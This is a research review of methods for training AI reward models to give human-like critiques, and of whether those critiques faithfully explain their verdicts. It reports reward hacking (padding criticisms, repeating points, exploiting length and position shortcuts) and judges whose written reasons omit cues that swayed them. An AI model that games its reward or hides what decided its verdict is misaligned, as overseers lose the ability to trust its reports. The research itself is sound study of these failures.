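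### Rationale consistency

Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a measure of how far a model's reasons agree with people's, which they call *rationale consistency*. They applied it to 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3:

1. GPT-5 splits the written human reasons for each preference into separate points. It removes duplicates, vague remarks and anything that doesn't identify a problem with an answer. Each comparison has between three and seven points.
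2. The model under test lists five reasons, in order of importance, and gives its verdict.
3. Another language model scores how well each of these reasons matches each human point, from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same problem with the same evidence).
4. Each reason is paired with at most one human point, and each human point with at most one reason, in whatever way gives the highest total score.

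Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the model recovers:

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / hₖ

N is the number of comparisons, Sₖ is the highest total score for comparison k, and hₖ is the number of human points.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. People preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. Their reasons were very different:

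| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | missed | matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | matched |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 = 0% | 3/4 = 75% |

Both models have an outcome accuracy of 100% on this comparison. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear layout, and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. It accepted the heading without checking the length of either answer. Under the one-to-one rule, a single broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" could earn at most 25%, even if it touched on every point.

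Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their outcome accuracy was similar. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 for rationale consistency. Scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching. The models also ranked similarly on a separate set of creative writing comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

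It is hard to judge how bad 0.4 is without knowing how well one person's reasons would match another's. For the creative writing set, three people annotated each of 350 comparisons, and the researchers discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed. A model can also lose points for giving a valid reason that nobody wrote down. Because GPT-5 kept only the problems people found, a model gets no credit for correctly explaining what is good about an answer.

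The researchers call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Here it means only that the model's reasons don't match people's.

### Rewarding both the reasons and the verdict

To train a generative reward model, Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards:

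R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is the average precision of the reasons, which also depends on their order. At each position where a reason matches a human point, the program calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human points.

Suppose there are four human points and the model lists five reasons. If only the first three reasons match, R_rationale is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If only the last three match, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. The model therefore gets a higher reward when it lists the important reasons first. If its verdict is wrong, it gets no reward in either case.

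The reward has to cover the verdict as well as the reasons, because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its critiques.

They compared the combined reward with a reward for the verdict alone, using the same training procedure for both. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle errors without being misled by style, and JudgeBench tests it on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions:

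| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Before this training, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25%. Verdict-only training lowered it to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. On creative writing, which was not part of the training, verdict-only training lowered it from 24% to 17%, while the combined reward left it almost unchanged at 25%.

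The two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer who tracked only outcome accuracy would not have noticed that the reasons were getting worse. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Binghai Wang and colleagues explain that checking evidence takes effort and earns little extra reward when only the verdict counts. With the combined reward, the share fell below 0.1%. Some of that fall may be a change in writing style, since the human points describe only problems and a model can match them by listing faults.

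### Other ways to reward a critique

Zongqi Wang and colleagues had published a similar method, RM-NLHF, a month earlier, in January 2026. R-Align appeared in February. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, followed in October. The methods differ in how much a correct verdict is worth when the critique is poor:

| Method | Correct verdict, good critique | Correct verdict, poor critique | Wrong verdict |
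|---|---|---|---|
| Binghai Wang and colleagues | up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R-Align | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RM-NLHF | 1 + λ | 1 | 0 |
| EnGRICH | up to 1 + λ | 1 | 0 |

The first two methods give a correct verdict with entirely wrong reasons no more reward than a wrong verdict. The other two add a bonus for a good critique. None of the four rewards a good critique that ends in the wrong verdict. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues removed this restriction, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%.

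They also compared ways of deciding whether a critique is good, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether each critique was correct, it agreed with their labels 73% of the time. When they had it compare the critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92%. For GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the large differences suggest that human critiques provide information that these models couldn't reliably supply.

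The choice of score also affects what the reward model learns to write. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues rewarded the share of human points recovered, the model wrote an excessive number of criticisms, which made it more likely that some would match. Accuracy on other tests then fell. They switched to F1, which also penalises points that match nothing. Late in longer training runs, the model began repeating the same criticism, which raised its reward, so they had the scoring model check for repetition. The average precision used by Binghai Wang and colleagues has a related weakness, because extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score.

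### When human critiques are scarce

Most preference datasets record people's verdicts on which response is better, but not their reasons. RM-NLHF had human critiques for about 36,000 of its 164,000 training comparisons. Rewarding the model's critiques on those comparisons and only its verdicts on the rest worked worse than rewarding only verdicts on all of them. Zongqi Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the reward each critique would have received if a human critique had been available, and used its predictions for the remaining comparisons. They kept updating this second model because it became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

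With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when the reward ignored critiques. (The paper prints an average of 64.8% for the first figure, which doesn't match the seven scores beside it.)

R-Align uses reference reasons written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined reviews that people had written. For the other datasets, Gemini was given the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it. During training, a separate language model judged whether each critique identified the main reasons in the reference. For most of the data, R-Align therefore rewards critiques that match Gemini's explanation of why people preferred an answer.

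Lai and colleagues define spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose critiques don't match the reference. On HelpSteer3, the share was 46.9% for Qwen3-14B after verdict-only training and 29.2% after R-Align. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of any model, 5.6%, but it had also written the references and judged the matches.

EnGRICH tries to learn general criteria from a small number of human critiques. Li and colleagues used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with verdicts alone. One model learns to write a rubric for each comparison, which is a list of points that a good critique should cover. Another model then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is:

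q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With two matched points, one missing and one incorrect, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the incorrect point were missing instead, q would be 4/6, or about 0.67, so an incorrect point lowers q more than a missing one does.

EnGRICH also uses the rubric when every judgement the model writes for a comparison reaches the wrong verdict. Those judgements all score zero, so the model has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then gives the model one of them, along with the rubric and the labels but not the correct verdict, and asks for a revision. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original.

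Li and colleagues also retested the two earlier methods that use human critiques. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Binghai Wang and colleagues | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither earlier method clearly beat verdict-only training here. The comparison is uneven for the method of Binghai Wang and colleagues, which needs human reasons and so could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons, while RM-NLHF used all of them. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, on smaller models than the main ones in the original papers, so the tests don't refute the earlier results. But they suggest that the benefit of rewarding critiques depends heavily on the model and training set-up.

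EnGRICH's gain depends on correct verdicts as well as human critiques. Li and colleagues keep training the rubric writer alongside the reward model. Where there are no human critiques, they reward the rubric writer for rubrics that give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. When they stopped this further training on Gemma, leaving rubrics learned only from 12,000 human critiques, average accuracy fell to 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training.

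Still, the human critiques seem to help. Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 verdicts and varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. With more critiques, both the model's accuracy and the quality of its own critiques improved. Shuffling the human critiques among comparisons, a control like the random marks used with classifiers, would test more strictly whether their content matters.

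### Effects on the trained chatbot

A reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons poorly predicts how well it trains a chatbot. Lai and colleagues show this with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On three benchmarks, their outcome accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. But on HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

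The researchers used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same chatbot, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and general ability, but the one trained with RRM-32B became much worse. We would expect this if the chatbot had learned to exploit a shortcut in RRM-32B's verdicts. However, the two reward models differ in size and training as well as in their critiques, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

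Lai and colleagues then compared several reward models by the average performance of the chatbots trained with them. On HelpSteer3, this performance correlated at 0.37 with outcome accuracy and at 0.95 with the share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons were right. The set of reward models was small and consisted mostly of versions of Qwen3, so one very bad model could strongly affect the correlation.

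Controlled comparisons are better evidence, because the reward models start from the same base and differ mainly in their reward. Several teams report gains over verdict-only training:

- Binghai Wang and colleagues tested chatbots on Arena Hard v2, which compares their answers with those of a reference model. The score for creative writing was 62.0% with the verdict-only reward model and 69.1% with the combined one. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals.
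- Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared two chatbots directly. The one trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. A preference for length is therefore unlikely to explain the result.
- Lai and colleagues report an average over eight tests of 59.7% with R-Align and 57.6% with verdict-only training for their smaller reward model, and 61.7% and 59.4% for the larger one. With the smaller one, the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 30.3% to 26.9%.
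- Li and colleagues report scores two to three points higher with EnGRICH on three tests.

Language models judged many of these comparisons, and they can share reward models' preferences for style. Answers were shorter with RM-NLHF, which addresses this concern about length but not about formatting or tone.

### Scoring a critique without human reasons

All of these methods reward agreement with reference reasons, or with criteria derived from them. A critique can be valid without resembling the reference, and it can resemble the reference while making false claims. Sun and colleagues therefore developed DeCert, published in October 2026, which still needs human verdicts but no reference reasons. It scores three properties of a critique:

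- *Soundness* is whether the critique's claims are true and its conclusions follow from them. A conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on.
- *Coverage* is whether the critique addresses the issues that matter. A language model lists up to six of these from the prompt and the two answers, without seeing the critique or its verdict.
- *Decision support* is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

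The third score is calculated by assuming the worst about anything the critique leaves out. For general conversation, DeCert gives weights of 0.30 to correctness, 0.30 to following instructions, 0.25 to completeness and 0.15 to clarity. If a critique shows that A is clearly better on the first two and doesn't mention the others, the worst case is that B is clearly better on completeness and clarity. A's advantage would then be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the verdict for A is still justified, and the score is (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60. If the critique showed only that A was more correct, the worst case would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and the score would be 0.30.

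DeCert combines the three scores by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a critique can't make up for false claims by covering more issues. Sun and colleagues then collect eight judgements of each comparison and train the reward model to prefer the best to the worst. Judgements with correct verdicts always rank above those with wrong ones. When all eight verdicts are correct, training on verdicts alone can't distinguish the judgements, but DeCert can still pair a well-justified one with a poorly justified one.

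DeCert reduced the effect of the position shortcut. The share of HelpSteer3 pairs that Llama-3.1-8B judged correctly in both orders rose from 45.2% to 60.0%, although the training never swapped the order of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 53.6% to 62.9%. These gains are relative to models without any of this training, so they include the effect of learning from correct verdicts. The same measure rose by 6.2 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 on JudgeBench when pairs in which both verdicts were correct were added to verdict-only training. These increases better estimate the critique scores' contribution, though the additional training pairs might also have helped.

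DeCert also slightly increased agreement with human reasons, although it never used them in training. On the HelpSteer3 points compiled by Binghai Wang and colleagues, average precision was 0.21 for the base model, 0.22 after training without the pairs that differed only in their critiques, and 0.26 after training with them. So people's reasons and well-supported reasons seem to overlap, but a model can improve at one without closely matching the other.

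Sun and colleagues also tested whether critiques change when the answers do. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, for instance by introducing or removing an error. Llama updated its assessment of that issue in its critique 88.9% of the time with DeCert and 64.5% of the time without it. The critiques therefore became more sensitive to the answers' content, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the critiques reflect how the model reached its verdict.

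## Whether a human-like critique shows what decided the verdict

Rationale consistency measures plausibility, as the explanation loss does for classifiers. A high score shows that the model can critique the two answers as a person would. The critique is faithful only if the reasons it gives also helped to produce the verdict, which the score doesn't measure.

A reward model's design limits how much its critique can affect its score. A scalar reward model that writes critiques as an extra task can calculate the score before writing the critique, so deleting the critique would not change any score. Learning to write critiques may still improve the scores indirectly, because the two outputs share most of the network's weights.

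In a generative reward model, the verdict comes after the critique and can depend on it. But both answers are still part of the model's input when it produces the verdict, so it can also use them directly. If x is the prompt, A and B are the answers, c is a critique and v is the verdict, then:

P(v | x, A, B) = Σ_c P(c | x, A, B) · P(v | x, A, B, c)

The sum runs over all the critiques the model might write. A shortcut such as length can affect either probability on the right:

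- In *bypass*, the model writes a fair critique and then picks the longer answer regardless. Length affects the verdict directly.
- In *rationalisation*, length affects which critique the model writes. The critique lists the shorter answer's faults and the longer one's merits, and the verdict follows from it.

Bypass can leave visible contradictions between the critique and the verdict, like those that appeared when Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons. Rationalisation is harder to notice because the critique and the verdict always agree.

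### Two judges with the same reward

Suppose two judges assess the same 100 pairs of answers. The length judge always picks the longer answer, which people preferred in 80 of the pairs. The reasons judge decides by weighing the points in its critique, and it also picks the preferred answer in 80 pairs. Both judges' critiques get a rationale score of 0.75 on every pair. If training multiplies that score by 1 for a correct verdict and by 0 for a wrong one, each judge's average reward is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

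Now trim or pad the answers so that the other one in each pair is longer, without changing which is better:

| | Length judge | Reasons judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original pairs | 80 | 80 |
| Average reward on the original pairs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct after reversing length | 20 | about 80 |
| Average reward after reversing length | 0.15 | about 0.60 |

The two judges also get the same average reward on the original pairs if the reward adds a bonus for the critique instead of multiplying by its score. If the reward for a correct verdict is 1 + λq, where q is the critique's score, both judges average 0.80 × (1 + 0.75λ).

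A judge could write a good critique even if the critique had no effect on its verdict, partly because people often find faults in both answers. In the comparison of advertisements for Tips, they found three faults in A and one in B. A critique could list all four and be consistent with either verdict.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts in their tests almost always came with flawed critiques. This is evidence against simple bypass, because if verdicts ignored critiques, a wrong verdict should come with a good critique about as often as a correct one does. But rationalisation would produce the same pattern, because a judge that favours the longer answer would write a misleading critique whenever the longer answer is worse. Its wrong verdicts already earn zero in training, so the misleading critiques would not lower its average reward, which would still be 0.60 in the example.

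### Explanations as an extra output

Experiments on classifiers show that learning to write explanations can reduce or increase reliance on shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained models to give a label and then explain it in free text. The label comes first, so it can't depend on the explanation, which makes the setup similar to a scalar reward model that writes critiques as an extra task.

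The researchers trained more than 700 models, using two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The tasks were natural language inference on SNLI and multiple-choice questions that require common sense. To measure reliance on shortcuts, the researchers looked for words that were unusually common with a particular answer in the training data. These words point to the correct answer in "easy" test examples and to a wrong answer in "hard" ones. Much higher accuracy on the easy examples suggests that a model relies on such words.

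On SNLI, training with explanations made BART and GPT-2 models more robust when data was scarce, but with more data it made all of them except the larger BART worse on the hard examples. At every amount of data, T5 models trained with explanations did worse on HANS, the set of pairs on which simple rules about syntax fail. For the larger T5, however, the gap between easy and hard examples shrank with 5,000 or more training examples.

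Within each family, the larger model usually gained more from explanations or lost less. The results on common-sense questions were less consistent, and most gains on hard questions were no bigger than the standard error.

The content of the explanations mattered too. The next table shows results for the larger BART model with 1,000 SNLI training examples, averaged over five runs. For the last column, Ross, Peters and Marasović shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their sentence pairs.

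| Measure | Labels only | Change with matching explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy on hard pairs | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Gap between easy and hard pairs | 14.7 points | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| Accuracy on pairs edited to change the answer | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Accuracy on HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

General regularisation can't explain these gains, since shuffled explanations lowered every score except accuracy on HANS, which stayed close to 50%. But the changes in the gap are uncertain, with standard errors of 1.9 and 2.9 points.

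Explanations of why the correct choice was right raised accuracy on the hard common-sense questions by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other choices were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and shortening them did not remove the harm. Critiques of chatbots' answers also mostly point out faults, but the result may not carry over to them. Faults often decide which of two answers people prefer, whereas someone can answer a question about where to get a dog without considering why a rug is a bad choice.

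### When only the labels change

Another way to find a hidden influence is to change something irrelevant and leave the texts alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge *cue-invariant* if such a change affects neither its verdicts nor its explanations. If r is the verdict, X the texts and C the irrelevant cue, the condition for verdicts is:

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

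They consider cue invariance necessary for reliable explanations but not sufficient. A judge that always picked the first text would meet this condition too.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. The models were given ordinary prompts and had no special training on critiques. In most tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92.

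Labels then attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software that extracts sentences. In other conditions, Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels or replaced them with a placebo, a badge that looked credible but conveyed nothing about quality. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose summary 1 when the prompt simply asked for a verdict and a brief explanation:

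| Judge | No labels | Labels | Swapped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges were close to evenly divided without labels, but with labels three of them chose summary 1 every time, even though the summaries had not changed. The results for swapped labels are puzzling. If the judges simply favoured the language model, swapping should have moved them toward summary 2, but they all still preferred summary 1. The paper interprets this as a lack of label influence in its main text but as strong influence in its appendix. Any labels at all may have pushed the judges toward summary 1.

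The explanations also seem to have changed, even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations with and without labels. By their formula, a distance that large would mean the two explanations' vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two defences of the same choice. The figure may instead be another measure they define, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

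Their test of length is easier to interpret. When they padded one summary with fluent but redundant text, verdicts shifted toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language consistent with the padding, as we would expect if the judge treated extra length as useful detail. A more confident tone shifted verdicts by about the same amount.

Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to have the judge consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, but this did not keep irrelevant cues out of the verdict. Without labels, judges using this prompt declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons, which is sensible for such similar summaries. With labels, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, and most of the other verdicts favoured summary 1. Padding also had a slightly larger effect than with the simple prompt.

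The other remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, worked much better. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, before it gives any scores. It then has to score the summaries from those notes alone, without revising them. With this method, padding shifted verdicts by at most 2 points, and labels had almost no effect.

Much of this stability came from ties, which made up 82% to 94% of verdicts with or without labels. A tie was usually the right answer here, but reward models generally have to choose. A judge that always declared a tie would also pass all these tests. The experiments cover only summaries, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

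### Cues missing from the written reasons

Readers could at least learn of an irrelevant influence if the judge's explanation mentioned it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added an invented remark about each text, such as a claim that it was written in 1950 or in 2025, and then swapped the remarks.

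The table shows the results for stories. "Shift" is the change, in percentage points, in how often a judge chose the first story after the swap. A positive shift means the judge favoured the newer story or the educated author. "Mentioned" is the share of written reasons that referred to the remark.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
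| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Across all the remarks and judges, the average rate of mentions was 10% for factual answers and 2% for stories. The mentions for factual answers came mainly from two judges. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen's reasons and 46% of Gemma's, and their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier and smaller experiment of the same kind, found that the written reasons never acknowledged the cues.

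Mentioning a feature doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. When the remarks gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its reasons about factual answers and Gemma in 25%, but their verdicts barely changed. A reader who relied on the written reasons would therefore have worried about ethnicity, which had little effect, and missed Claude 3 Haiku's strong preference for recent stories.

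A critique written before the verdict might omit less than these figures suggest. The prompt asked for the verdict first and then a brief reason, so the judges had little room to mention everything. Some of the remarks could also be reasonable evidence, such as one attributing a factual answer to an expert. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently. But Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report in which reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

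Scoring a model's critique by its agreement with human critiques would not penalise the model for omitting a shortcut it used. Nobody who wrote a critique for HelpSteer3 would have given length alone as the reason for preferring an answer, so a model's critique that admitted this reason would not match any point a person made. Rewarding human-like reasons could therefore teach a model to leave a shortcut out of its critique without teaching it to stop using the shortcut.

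### Better explanations and unchanged sensitivity

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on written reasons makes a model's decisions depend more on the evidence cited for them. Their models judged whether an image would persuade someone to follow a message. Before training, the models often used a shortcut, treating anything related to the message as persuasive. For "Make coffee at home", one model judged an image persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although people had not found the image persuasive.

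The researchers trained four small models to write an explanation and then a decision. Larger models had written the training explanations, which covered both the whole scene and its details, and sometimes included evidence against the decision. Lee and colleagues then measured three properties:

- *Groundedness* is whether the image supports the explanation's claims.
- *Consistency* is whether the decision follows from the explanation.
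- *Sensitivity* is whether the model becomes less confident in its decision when the cited evidence gets weaker. GPT-5 turned each explanation into an instruction for an image editor, which then weakened that evidence in the picture.

Training raised average groundedness from 61.5% to 79.3% and consistency by about nine points. But the untrained models had the highest average sensitivity, and one of the four models became notably less sensitive after training. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training explanations mixed important details with minor ones, so the models learned to cite both.

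This is a clear case of explanations improving without a matching change in what the decision depends on. But the task was different, and models rather than people wrote the explanations. Annotators also judged that only 74.9% of the edits changed the image's persuasiveness as intended. Training did make explanations that relied on the coffee-machine kind of shortcut less common in three of the four models.

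The closest test on reward models examined critiques rather than verdicts. When Sun and colleagues edited an answer to change an important issue, DeCert training made the critique more likely to reflect the edit. With this training, the share of critiques that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen. However, a judge could pass this test even if its verdict bypassed the critique and still depended on length.

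### What better verdicts show

A developer might reply that this doesn't matter as long as the verdicts are good, because a chatbot learns only from the verdict or score. Several teams found that reward models trained on critiques produced better chatbots than controls trained only on verdicts. These comparisons are stronger evidence than any measure of how human a critique looks, because a reward model that relied more on shortcuts should have produced worse chatbots.

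Swapping the order of the answers also tests a model's behaviour. Nobody prefers an answer because it came first, so a verdict that changes with the order must depend partly on something that isn't a human reason. On HelpSteer3, DeCert training reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 38.8% to 25.8% for Llama and from 32.1% to 18.6% for Qwen. Order still influenced many verdicts after training that rewarded matching reference reasons. Sun and colleagues retested an 8-billion-parameter R-Align model trained this way, and swapping changed 27.8% of its verdicts. It picked the preferred answer in 70.4% of pairs in their original order but in only 56.7% in both orders.

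Better verdicts don't show that the critique produced them, however. Training on critiques might improve the network's general grasp of quality, and the verdict could draw on that directly. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the quality of critiques and the accuracy of verdicts can move separately. They removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time from a Gemma model:

| Version | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Agreement with human critiques (F1) | Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques |
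|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 19.4 | 17.1% |
| No revision of wrong judgements | 69.3% | 18.2 | 19.9% |
| No reward for critiques | 68.2% | 15.0 | 25.8% |
| Critique guidance only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 17.4 | 22.1% |
| Rubric writer frozen after initial training | 66.7% | 16.4 | 23.0% |

The full method was best on every measure, which supports training on critiques. Among the reduced versions, the one without revisions had the most accurate verdicts and the most human-like critiques. The version without a reward for human-like critiques had the least human-like ones, but its verdicts were still more accurate than those of the remaining two versions. Its lead over them was less than two points, so this result is only suggestive.

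Li and colleagues also trained chatbots with each reward model. On all three tests, training with Binghai Wang and colleagues' reward led to slightly lower scores than training with a verdict-only reward. The creative writing scores were 18.9 and 19.2, respectively, compared with 21.4 for EnGRICH. As in Li and colleagues' benchmark comparison, Binghai Wang and colleagues' method could use only a fifth of the training data, but rewarding human-like reasons still doesn't guarantee a better chatbot.

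### Tests that would decide

Experiments could distinguish bypass and rationalisation from a judge that bases its verdict on sound reasons. If the suspected shortcut is length, we would expect these results:

| Test | Bypass | Rationalisation | Sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the critique with one that favours the other answer | verdict stays | verdict changes | verdict usually changes |
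| Reverse which answer is longer | verdict changes, critique stays | both change | both stay |
| Train a chatbot with the judge | answers get longer | answers get longer | answers get better |

Replacing the critique is the most direct test of whether the verdict depends on it. The researcher keeps the prompt and answers, inserts a different critique before the verdict, and measures how much the verdict's probability changes. If the verdict depends on the critique, reversing the critique's decisive point should change that probability a lot, while paraphrasing the critique should change it little. Some resistance to the inserted critique is desirable, since a good judge might detect a false claim and reject it. Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to language models' step-by-step reasoning in 2023, but Binghai Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues report no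 such test among their main results.

Even a large effect from replacing critiques would not rule out rationalisation, so the test with reversed shortcuts is also necessary. Researchers have run that test on critique-trained reward models for position, by swapping the order of the answers, and partly for style, by using RM-Bench. But average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how often a change of style alone would change the verdict. Measuring that requires two versions of each pair that differ only in length or formatting, with the verdict and critique recorded for both.

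Shuffling critiques during training tests a different question, whether the gains require critiques that match their comparisons. Ross, Peters and Marasović ran this control on classifiers, but the main experiments on these reward models vary the type of reward or the number of critiques instead. If the reward multiplies the rationale score by the verdict, shuffled critiques would match almost nothing, so nearly every reward would be zero and the model would learn very little. A fairer version would give each correct verdict a rationale score taken at random from another comparison. The rewards would keep the same range and average but carry no information about the critique.

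Training a chatbot for a long time is the hardest test of a reward model, because the chatbot can find and exploit even a weak preference for length. Critique-trained reward models have been only partly tested this way. Li and colleagues trained each chatbot for 100 steps, and the other comparisons mostly report scores at the end of training. A stronger test would train for longer, track length and formatting, and have people rate the answers at several points. It would also recheck the reward model on the chatbot's latest answers. The length judge was right on 80% of the original pairs because longer answers there were usually better, but that would soon stop being true if a chatbot learned to pad its answers.
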